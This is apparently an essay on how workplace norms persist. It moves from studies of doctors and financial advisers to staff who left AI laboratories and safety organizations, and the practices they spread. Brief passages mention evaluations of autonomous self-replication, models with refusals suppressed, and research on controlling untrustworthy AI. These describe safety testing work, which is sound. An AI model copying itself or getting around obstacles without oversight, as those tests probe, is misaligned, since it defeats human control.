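Studies of people early in their careers cannot show that older people are harder to change, but Molitor's data on cardiologists allow a direct comparison. Those who moved less than eight years after finishing their specialist training adapted about as much as those who moved later. However, even the younger ones had been through medical school, residency and a three-year fellowship before they could practise independently, so any sensitive period in medicine may have ended before Molitor's data began.

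Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, studied financial advisers who were already at work when a merger gave them new colleagues. An adviser who wants to cheat clients might look for a firm that tolerates it, but has little control over whom the firm merges with. Advisers in different branches of the same firm also gained different colleagues, so the researchers could compare branches that had gone through the same merger. They identified misconduct from customers' complaints.

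Advisers who met a new colleague with a history of misconduct became about 37% more likely to commit misconduct themselves, and the influence was stronger between people of similar backgrounds. Dimmock and colleagues estimated that each case led to another 0.59 cases on average. This matches a simple chain in which each case leads directly to 0.37 more, since 0.37 + 0.37² + 0.37³ + … = 0.37/0.63 ≈ 0.59.

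The merger result shows that people can pick up a norm from their colleagues even after the start of their careers. Young people may still be more impressionable, but testing that would require comparing newer and older advisers in the same mergers. The result fits Tilcsik's view that transitions matter more than age, since a merger unsettles routines and brings new people to learn from. It does not show how long the influence would last if the two groups separated again.

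If a merger can change an adviser in mid-career, an executive's habits at fifty may come from a later job rather than the first. This makes it harder to trace a norm to a first employer. Researchers who record only the first employer will credit it with some of what later employers taught, especially when people move between similar firms.

### Rewards and authority

Whether a habit lasts seems to depend partly on how the new workplace responds to it. Misconduct can bring in money for a financial adviser, so an adviser who copies it may be rewarded until someone complains. In Molitor's study, cardiologists changed more when they moved to a more aggressive hospital than when they moved to a more cautious one, by about 0.27 points for every point of difference between the hospitals. Aggressive habits thus lasted better than cautious ones. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason, because a cardiologist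 who does less than local colleagues is easier to blame if the patient dies than one who does more.

Chen's results do not fit this neatly, because doctors who had trained in high-spending regions showed no sign of that training when they worked in low-spending ones. Relatively few doctors made that move, so the comparison is less precise, and overall spending reflects many decisions besides one heart procedure. Low-spending regions may also discourage excess in ways that a cautious hospital does not, for instance by having fewer specialists to refer patients to.

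People can keep their old habits where a workplace tolerates a range of them. The obstetricians Epstein and Nicholson studied worked in the same markets for years without their habits converging, and each could go on making much the same decisions. By contrast, a call-centre worker whose old way of handling customers leads to worse results every day has a reason to drop it, though the penalty that Dokko and colleagues found suggests that some people are slow to do so.

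People can also look for a workplace that suits them. Van Parys found that expensive doctors who remained in emergency medicine tended to move to expensive departments as they gained experience. Their habits lasted partly because they had found places where such habits were normal. If an employer's alumni join one another's firms, their shared norms could persist in the same way, since they would face little pressure from new colleagues to change.

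Authority probably matters as well. A cardiologist who joins a hospital has to work with its staff, equipment and procedures, and most of her old habit disappears within a year. A chief executive can decide how much the company borrows and spends, so a preference formed twenty years earlier can become policy for thousands of people. Founders have even more freedom. This would help explain why Schoar and Zuo found traces of chief executives' first years of work after so long. Another possible reason is that boards choose chief executives partly for their style, while hospitals may care less about a cardiologist's catheterization rate.

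A good test would follow the same people from junior to senior posts. A doctor might adopt a new hospital's practices within a year, then return to those of her training hospital once she runs the department. If many people did this, studies of ordinary staff who change jobs would underestimate how much an early employer can influence the organizations its alumni later lead.

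## Former staff of AI laboratories and the norms they carried

Dario Amodei rose from researcher at Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, to vice-president of research at OpenAI, and then to chief executive of Anthropic, which he and a group of OpenAI colleagues founded in 2021. As founders, they could set Anthropic's rules themselves. If early employers strongly influence the organizations their alumni build, AI laboratories are a good place to look for that influence.

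Imprinting is hard to measure among former staff of AI laboratories. They have founded only a few well-known companies, and journalists write mostly about the successful ones. The evidence consists of career histories, company documents and interviews with founders. No study has measured laboratory staff's beliefs both before they joined and after they left.

### Who went where

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, came from Google Brain, but other founders came from universities and technology start-ups. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, mattered to OpenAI mainly as a rival. In a May 2015 email that later became public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk, his future co-founder at OpenAI, that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do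 it first.

OpenAI had just 375 full-time employees when Victor and Holmes reported, in *OpenAI Is Making Headlines. It’s Also Seeding Talent Across Silicon Valley*, that its alumni already held top positions at other AI firms or had founded their own. By August 2024, only three of its 11 founding members still worked there, according to The Information.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) traces many of these moves, and the technology news site Verdict describes several more. The table lists some of the best-known companies. "Open weights" means a company publishes the numbers its model learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and change the model.

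| Company | Founders' main earlier laboratories | Early direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Safety research alongside its own large models | Fletcher and Khan |
| Mistral | DeepMind and Meta | Efficient models, many with open weights | Fletcher and Khan |
| xAI | OpenAI and DeepMind | The Grok chatbot | Fletcher and Khan |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | A safe superintelligence before any product | Fletcher and Khan |
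| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | Tools for adapting models | Verdict |
| AMI Labs | Meta | Models that simulate physical surroundings | Verdict |

*DeepMind's Offspring Proliferate*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a count of nearly 200 former employees of Google's DeepMind who founded or joined start-ups. The figure combines founders with other recruits, so it gives little indication of how many companies DeepMind's alumni lead. According to the article, former colleagues often invest in one another's firms, as PayPal's alumni did.

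The departures continued in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, had left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence. In August, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean left with three well-known colleagues to start Discovery Loop.

Many founders have gone back to large laboratories. The clearest example is Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded with about twenty former OpenAI employees, by Verdict's count. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, had left for Meta by October 2025. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that at least two more researchers were leaving that week, one for OpenAI. Investors seemed untroubled, as The Information's *Thinking Machines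 Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the company's value in its next funding round at $40 billion or more.

Zoph and Metz did not stay at OpenAI either. Metz moved to Meta in August 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). In the same week, Zoph announced that he was joining Google DeepMind. He had earlier spent six years at Google Brain (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*). His career has run from Google to OpenAI, to Thinking Machines, back to OpenAI and back to Google, so it will be hard to tell which employer a familiar habit in his new team came from.

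### How fast people move

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of about 535 million employment records to map moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of recruiting firms received 55.8% of the people who moved out of AI jobs in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Yet the firms at the centre of the network changed often. In the United States, about 73% kept their position from one year to the next, compared with about 91% in the network of other jobs.

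Li and colleagues suggest that workers carry practical knowledge between firms. After adjusting for workforce size and other factors, they found that a firm whose position in the network improved by one standard deviation had a market value about 2.3% higher the following year. But they did not measure what anyone knew or believed, and a firm with good prospects may attract both investors and recruits.

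Their method also misses some of the moves that matter most here. It counts only moves between firms headquartered in the same region, so it would leave out Arthur Mensch's move from DeepMind, whose parent, Alphabet, is American, to found Mistral in France. It also treats all Alphabet companies as one firm, and its data end just as ChatGPT's success set off the fiercest competition for staff.

More recent data come from Zeki, a British company that tracked 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. According to Nolan, 25% of the people who left research and engineering jobs at DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, down from about twelve in 2023. The figures exclude managers and executives, who have the most power to set norms.

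An earlier report by the investment firm SignalFire found that staff moves favoured Anthropic even more strongly. Fortune (2025) gave the ratios as eight to one for moves between OpenAI and Anthropic, and almost eleven to one for moves between DeepMind and Anthropic. If these are counts of people, differences in company size explain part of the imbalance. If engineers at two companies were equally likely to switch, a company with four times as many engineers would lose four to its rival for each one it gained.

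Growth dilutes a founding group faster than departures do. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year, which multiplies it by 2.52. If that rate held for four years, the people present at the start would make up at most

1 / 2.52⁴ ≈ 2.5%

of the staff at the end, even if none of them had left. The same calculation gives about 7% for OpenAI, which grew by 97% a year, and 38% for DeepMind, which grew by 27%. Most people at Anthropic therefore cannot have learned its norms at OpenAI in 2020. Any norm that the founders brought must have survived through written rules, hiring, or newcomers who learned it from other newcomers.

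People also choose laboratories partly for their norms. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), leading researchers weigh factors including pay, computing power, a company's prospects and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. A researcher who joins Anthropic because of its stance on safety already holds that view when she arrives. If she later founds a cautious company, her time at Anthropic may have had little to do with its caution.

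Sometimes people leave because the laboratory has changed. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were "joining an AI research lab", then ended up building products for Google. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research. An alumnus who now founds an open, research-led company may be preserving the norms DeepMind had in 2018, even if they seem to be rebelling against DeepMind.

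### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

In December 2020, OpenAI announced Amodei's departure in friendly terms. It said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research.

Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that, while building the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI had come to believe strongly that models would keep improving with more computing power and that making them safe would take more than scale. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2022, he and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, described Anthropic as a focused research bet by a small group who already shared a vision.

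In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said the group left OpenAI over a disagreement about how to commercialize AI with enough care and honesty, and that he thought it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He rejected two popular explanations, that they left because of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft or because they disliked selling AI, and pointed out that he had helped commercialize GPT-3.

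The accounts are compatible, but they imply different kinds of company. A group that mainly preferred research to products would be expected to avoid selling products, and at first Anthropic did. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic has since become one of the largest sellers of AI models, which fits Amodei's explanation better than OpenAI's. However, he gave that explanation four years after leaving, when he was running a successful business and had reason to describe the split in a way that suited it.

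Anthropic's founders carried over much of their work from OpenAI. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked there on scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and size. Fletcher and Khan note that this work became the basis of Anthropic's strategy, so both companies developed their models from the same analysis. Anthropic also trained its models with human feedback, a method Amodei had helped develop at OpenAI. Chris Olah continued the research he had begun at Google Brain on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

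The founders' concern about safety is harder to credit to OpenAI. Amodei and Olah were both at Google Brain in June 2016 when they and four co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out practical research questions about preventing accidents. Amodei joined OpenAI later, and may have been attracted to it because he already cared about the subject. OpenAI gave him colleagues, influence and experience with the largest models of the time (Higgins's connections, confidence and capabilities), but he already held at least some of his beliefs about safety.

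OpenAI's leaders did not accept that they cared less about safety. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), they argued for releasing systems gradually so that people could find problems while the stakes were low. Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's leaders could thus agree that advanced AI was dangerous but disagree about when to release it.

Some later departures were less friendly. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable systems with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and moved to Anthropic. He said publicly that safety had lost out to products. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also moved to Anthropic that year to concentrate on safety research, but he said that OpenAI's leaders had supported such work.

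### Safety frameworks with capability thresholds

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A framework of this kind lists dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. For each ability, it sets a capability threshold at which the company promises stronger safeguards, and it commits the company to testing whether its models are approaching that threshold. Anthropic modelled its levels on the safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

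OpenAI had no such framework when Anthropic's founders left. The closest thing was its 2018 charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Like the policy, the charter made a promise that depended on how capable AI became, but it did not say how to measure that capability, and it concerned another group's progress rather than the dangers of OpenAI's own models.

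Former OpenAI staff carried the idea, though not only through Anthropic. Anthropic thanked an evaluation group, now called METR, for its help with the policy. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, led the group, which was then part of a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, another OpenAI alumnus. So people from OpenAI developed the norm together after leaving the company.

Other companies followed. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI produced theirs in early 2025. Anthropic's leaders had hoped for this. Amodei speaks of a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and competitors feel pressure to match it.

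Governments were also pressing companies to publish safety frameworks, so imitation is only part of the explanation. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and Samsung, promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. California and the European Union have since written similar duties into law or official codes, so a company that publishes a framework in 2026 may simply be following those rules.

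OpenAI's alumni therefore created the norm rather than inheriting it from the company. Rivals imitated it, and governments then made it hard to avoid. Because it has spread to Google DeepMind and Meta, having a framework no longer shows that a company is connected to OpenAI.

Even among OpenAI's descendants, a match would prove little. If 60% of large AI companies published a framework regardless of their ancestry, the chance that four given companies all did so would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. That is too high to rule out coincidence, and the calculation assumes that the companies decide independently, although they face the same laws.

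### Staged release and system cards

Staged release is a much more plausible example of an inherited norm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, after watching for misuse. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to win attention. Amodei was an author of the paper that introduced GPT-2, and Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy work and later co-founded Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's report on the release strategy.

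Anthropic's early handling of Claude followed similar reasoning. The company first kept the model for research, then tested it with a few partners, and opened it to the public in March 2023. OpenAI had this norm before Anthropic's founders left, and they had helped apply it. But Google, which had no OpenAI alumni in charge, was also slow to release its chatbots, so caution about new models was not unique to OpenAI and its alumni. The idea of planning a release in steps and publicly explaining the reasons is the more distinctive inheritance.

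Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, and in September 2023 they released their first model by posting a link that let anyone download the weights. Fletcher and Khan connect this openness to the founders' time at Meta, which is plausible because Meta had published the weights of many models. But as a small European company, Mistral also had a commercial reason to give away what its American rivals charged for.

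System cards have a more complicated history. A system card, which a company publishes when it releases a model, describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. It grew out of the model card, a shorter form that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, had proposed in 2018. OpenAI wrote model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3 while Amodei's group was still there. It then published longer system cards for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic's founders had left more than a year before the first of these, so they can only have learned of the longer form as outsiders. Anthropic called its own documents model cards until 2025, when it adopted the name "system card".

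The practice of documenting models passed from Google to OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders could have brought it with them from there. But the later, more detailed version spread between rivals. Someone who compared only the finished documents from OpenAI and Anthropic might wrongly conclude that the whole practice was inherited.

Thinking Machines is a second test case, because its founders left OpenAI after system cards had become routine there. The company published a model card with its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. According to NVIDIA's documentation for the model, the safety tests covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They included versions of the model with its refusals suppressed, to show what it could do if someone removed its safeguards.

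These are close to OpenAI's methods, but Murati and her colleagues could have known them without having worked there. OpenAI described a similar test in August 2025, when it released its own open-weight models, and most of Thinking Machines' founders had left OpenAI by then. Lilian Weng, a founder who had been OpenAI's head of safety systems, could have brought the general approach with her, but the founders could equally have learned of the particular test by reading about it.

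Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that publishing weights is irreversible and proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full model's weights were available immediately, while those of a smaller version would follow after testing. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in the opposite order, from smallest to largest. Murati's company seems to have kept the principle of staged release but used it to support open weights, which OpenAI had given up for its main models by 2020.

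Anthropic probably inherited staged release from OpenAI, the clearest case of inheritance among the norms considered here. But detailed system cards spread mainly by imitation, and laws now require some of the information they contain.

### Company forms that protect a mission

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit so that investors could not direct its work. By 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a company that could take investment but capped the returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company.

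Anthropic pursued the same goal by other means. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. In 2023 it described the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trustees choose some of the company's directors and were eventually to choose a majority. Shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but only with a very large majority.

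The former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic kept OpenAI's norm that a body without a financial interest should have some control over a company that builds advanced AI. They did not keep OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit owned and governed the business. The change looks like a reaction to the details of that structure, since they had worked under it, but they may just have wanted a form that investors understood better.

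OpenAI's version was tested in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Staff and investors revolted, and he returned five days later. Anthropic had already announced its trust, so it was not responding to these events. The crisis showed that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive has little force if most of the staff are ready to leave with him.

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, which brought its legal form closer to that of the company its former staff had founded. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint directors. The change took place partly under government supervision, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before allowing it. A researcher who compared the two companies only in 2026 could easily get the direction of influence wrong.

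People beyond OpenAI also believed in outside control. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they sold their company to Google, and spent years negotiating unsuccessfully for more independence. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, later set up Inflection AI as a public benefit corporation. People in both lineages had read the same arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, which could have led them to similar corporate structures even if they had never met.

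OpenAI's other alumni have been less consistent. xAI began as a benefit corporation but had dropped that status by 2024. Thinking Machines is also a public benefit corporation, but The Information reported in 2025 that Murati's vote on its board outweighed all the other directors' votes combined. In *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, Dina (2026) reported her argument that the AI industry has too few structural checks. Murati was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive during the crisis, which may have taught her that protecting founders from their boards is as important as protecting the public from founders. Her company's structure is better suited to protecting its founder.

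On balance, Anthropic inherited from OpenAI the aim of protecting a mission, but its mechanism for doing so was partly a reaction against OpenAI. That arrangement faces a harder test now that outside shareholders are involved. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that the company's shares were due to go on public sale on 19 November 2026.

### Restrictive exit agreements

Staff can carry bad norms from one company to another as well as good ones. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it, and not to reveal that they had signed. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their wealth. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then dropped the clause and released most former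 staff from the agreements.

Anthropic had used milder non-disparagement terms. McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had put standard promises not to criticize it in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to shares already earned. He said that Anthropic had since decided these promises conflicted with its mission, had begun removing them in June, and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

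The similar promises in the two companies' severance agreements are weak evidence that Anthropic inherited the practice from OpenAI. Such promises are common in American severance agreements, so Anthropic's lawyers could have supplied them without any help from OpenAI alumni. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was already using the harsher terms in 2020, when Amodei's group left. Anthropic's agreements lacked the feature that made OpenAI's unusual, the threat to shares already earned.

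Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of DeepMind's British employees had contracts that barred them from working for a competitor for up to a year after they left. OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily have used such clauses in California, which does not enforce them, so this difference in the laboratories' restrictions comes largely from where their staff work.

These companies took their restrictive agreements from ordinary business practice, so none needed to inherit them from a parent organization. Public criticism then led OpenAI and Anthropic to loosen theirs within weeks of each other. Governments have also limited such agreements. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, protects staff who report certain serious dangers.

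### Different companies from the same laboratory

Even if OpenAI gave its alumni a common imprint, the companies they founded differ on whether to sell products and publish model weights. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence on the principle that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The company had raised $7 billion by August 2026 but had not unveiled a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Anthropic sells its most capable models but does not publish their weights. Murati's company, Thinking Machines, does publish its weights. Its *Inkling* (2026) states that the model is not the strongest available, because the company wants customers to adapt it to their own needs.

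Sutskever and Murati both went through the crisis over Altman's removal from OpenAI. Sutskever voted to remove him, then signed the letter asking for his return. Both left OpenAI in 2024 and raised billions of dollars, but they settled on almost opposite ideas about when the public should get access to a new model. They disagreed about more than the Baxter managers who funded their research in opposite ways.

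In Fletcher and Khan's account, people with a strong interest in safety leave OpenAI for Anthropic or for new companies, while those with commercial interests stay or come back. Leike fits this pattern well, but Schulman less so, since he spent only about six months at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines as chief scientist. The account also risks circular reasoning, because a researcher's choice of employer is often the main public evidence of what they care about.

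A more persuasive argument is that the field is insular. Many of its leading companies were founded by people who learned to believe in very large language models at a handful of laboratories. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after 12 years at Meta, is a prominent exception, and his research group at Meta had long doubted that approach. Belief in very large models is probably the best candidate for a shared imprint among OpenAI's alumni, because it is common even to those who disagree about safety and products. But people who had never worked at OpenAI could also read the scaling laws that Kaplan and his colleagues published in 2020, and the success of ChatGPT persuaded people outside the company too.

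Any claim about an "OpenAI imprint" has to account for when people left, because OpenAI changed a great deal between its founding and 2024. Amodei's group left a research laboratory that had only just begun to sell access to a model. Murati's group left a company with a hugely popular product, soon after its board had tried and failed to replace its chief executive. Fletcher and Khan put the average stay of Thinking Machines' founders at OpenAI at three to four years, so many of them hardly knew the organization that Amodei had left. Differences between Anthropic and Thinking Machines can be good evidence against imprinting only if their founders had the same experience at OpenAI.

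Former colleagues can also come to take similar positions again long after a split. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported at the end of November that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted laboratories to agree on limits to AI's intelligence, with safeguards in place before each further step. Around the same time, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, the essay sets out what Amodei thinks AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own. The three men worked together when OpenAI's charter warned about a race that left too little time for safety. They may be returning to a belief they once shared, but they also face the same public pressure and can see the same rapid progress in their models.

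Surveys could help separate these explanations. A laboratory, or preferably an independent group, could ask recruits for their views on safety, openness and secrecy before their first day, two years later, and after they leave. Many applicants receive offers from more than one company, and comparing people who had the same offers would remove some of the selection effect, though it would not account for why one person chose Anthropic and another Meta.

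Studying mergers would remove more of the effect of people choosing their employers. In 2023 Google combined Google Brain with DeepMind, which gave hundreds of researchers colleagues and managers they had not chosen, as happened to the financial advisers whose firms merged. Publication records from before and after 2023 might show whether Google Brain's staff moved closer to DeepMind's in what they published and how openly, and whether those who later founded companies brought the new habits with them.

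## Former staff of AI safety organizations

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, published *AI safety via debate*, which proposed training AI systems by having them argue with each other before a human judge. By mid-2024, Irving was a research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, Christiano headed AI safety at its American counterpart, and Amodei ran Anthropic, whose models both institutes later tested. Such overlaps are common in AI safety because the field was tiny until recently, and a few organizations employed many of the people who now lead it.

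### The organizations that came first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an account by a long-serving researcher there, who warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. FHI began with three years of funding and three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. AI became one of its main subjects from about 2011. The university's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020, and it closed in April 2024.

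FHI hired researchers for two or three years, then offered an extension to only about 30% of them. Sandberg writes that this let it hire people who might not work out, and that those who stayed loved the work and were not careerists. Long-serving staff therefore resembled one another partly because FHI had kept the people who suited it, as Baxter did with its young assistants. Most of the others stayed only briefly, so a list of FHI alumni in influential jobs probably includes many people it chose not to keep.

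In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and now based in California. It studied how people could keep control of an AI far more capable than themselves. MIRI and FHI were close. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes, and staff of the two organizations met in 2012 to discuss their plans. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong of FHI and researchers at MIRI published a paper on "corrigibility", the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down.

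FHI's group blog, Overcoming Bias, led to the online forum LessWrong, where many people who never worked at FHI or MIRI read the same arguments as those who did. Someone who sounds like an alumnus of either organization may therefore just be a reader, and many recruits had probably absorbed the ideas before they started work.

Among MIRI's former staff, Buck Shlegeris co-founded Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and Evan Hubinger joined Anthropic. Anthropic is developing more capable AI, and MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to such development.

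Two other important sources of staff are OpenAI's early safety team and MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors. MATS began in the winter of 2021–22, with Hubinger among its first mentors, and now takes about 120 fellows at a time. Its mentoring resembles field training in the Dallas police, except that MATS fellows apply to particular mentors, who rank them, so a fellow and a mentor may already think alike before they meet.

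### From OpenAI to METR

Christiano ran a team at OpenAI that worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical research. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, left OpenAI in 2022 to form an evaluation group within ARC, according to a profile on PrivacyTools.

This group, ARC Evals, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a British government team that became the AI Safety Institute, reported that ARC Evals looked for "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model capable of this can copy itself, obtain money or computing power, and get around obstacles without human help.

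In September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC. A week later it published its case for responsible scaling policies, the kind of safety framework that Anthropic had just adopted. That December, according to its chronology, the group took its present name, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

Christiano then continued this work in government. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes his job as designing and running tests of advanced models for abilities that could threaten national security. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, a partly automated reference page, reports that he declined to join METR's board or advise it because of this post.

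OpenAI gave Christiano and Barnes experience with large models and contacts in the laboratories they later dealt with. Christiano's concern about AI probably predated his time there, since he was a graduate student at Berkeley when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and others in 2016. ARC Evals did its main work on autonomous replication after its founders had left OpenAI, so, as with safety frameworks, former colleagues developed the practice together in a new organization.

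### From FHI to GovAI, government and laboratories

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined FHI in 2017 to start a programme on how governments and companies should manage AI. It became FHI's largest team, then left the university in 2021. According to Sandberg, it left to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. It is now an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), run by Ben Garfinkel, a member of the original team.

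GovAI kept FHI's interest in advanced AI, several of its people and a major donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), but not FHI's way of working. Sandberg recalls that FHI had few planning meetings, little hierarchy and great tolerance of eccentrics. GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, about as many as FHI at its peak, but GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes research teams with named leaders, a people operations team and a new general counsel.

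Sandberg says one of FHI's mistakes was not building enough structure as it grew. GovAI's leaders may have learned from this, as Intel's founders learned from Fairchild's mistakes. But any nonprofit that rents its own offices and hires dozens of people needs managers, whatever its founders' past experience.

Jade Leung worked in Dafoe's team at FHI, then led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI, and joined the British taskforce in October 2023. She became chief technology officer of the institute that replaced it, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also lists her as the prime minister's AI adviser. Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind. Jan Leike worked on technical safety at FHI in 2016, before working at OpenAI and Anthropic.

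GovAI also lends its researchers to institutions that make policy. In 2025 it seconded staff to Britain's technology department and to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Markus Anderljung, one of GovAI's leaders, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI. Staff on secondment can carry a way of thinking into government without changing employer, so a list of former staff would miss them.

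### The first staff of the government institutes

When the investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the British taskforce in June 2023, its department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day: Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later, the research team had more than 50 years of such experience combined, with recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety groups, including Redwood Research. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at 150 years.

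Hogarth used this total as his main measure of progress. That almost guaranteed a team with similar backgrounds, because few people outside the large laboratories and safety groups had experience that counted toward it. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced Irving's appointment and named two other research directors, both Oxford academics. Irving had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, so he knew three of the organizations behind the models his institute would test.

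The taskforce's advisory board was more varied. It included Christiano, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a practising family doctor.

The American institute's leaders were even more varied. Of the seven the U.S. Department of Commerce had named by April 2024, only Christiano came from the network around OpenAI and FHI. The others included a Stanford political scientist, a former manager of military research programmes, and officials from the White House and the Commerce Department. But Christiano was in charge of testing, the work the network's members knew best, so the network's influence was strongest there.

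### Caution about publishing

FHI gave a lot of thought to when researchers should keep a discovery to themselves. In 2011 Bostrom published a classification of "information hazards", true information that can cause harm. He and two colleagues later described the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten research groups have found the same dangerous technique, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

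1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

even though each group is right nine times out of ten. Bostrom and his colleagues recommended that such groups defer to one another or, preferably, set up an institution to coordinate their decisions.

Miles Brundage, an FHI alumnus, helped bring this caution to OpenAI. While at FHI, he led a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, with Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI among his co-authors. The report suggested that researchers in some areas should assess the risks of their work before publishing it. Brundage joined OpenAI that year and helped write its 2019 report on the staged release of GPT-2. The norm that Anthropic inherited from OpenAI may go back partly to FHI. However, Clark and Amodei could have picked up the idea from working on the 2018 report, even if Brundage had never joined OpenAI.

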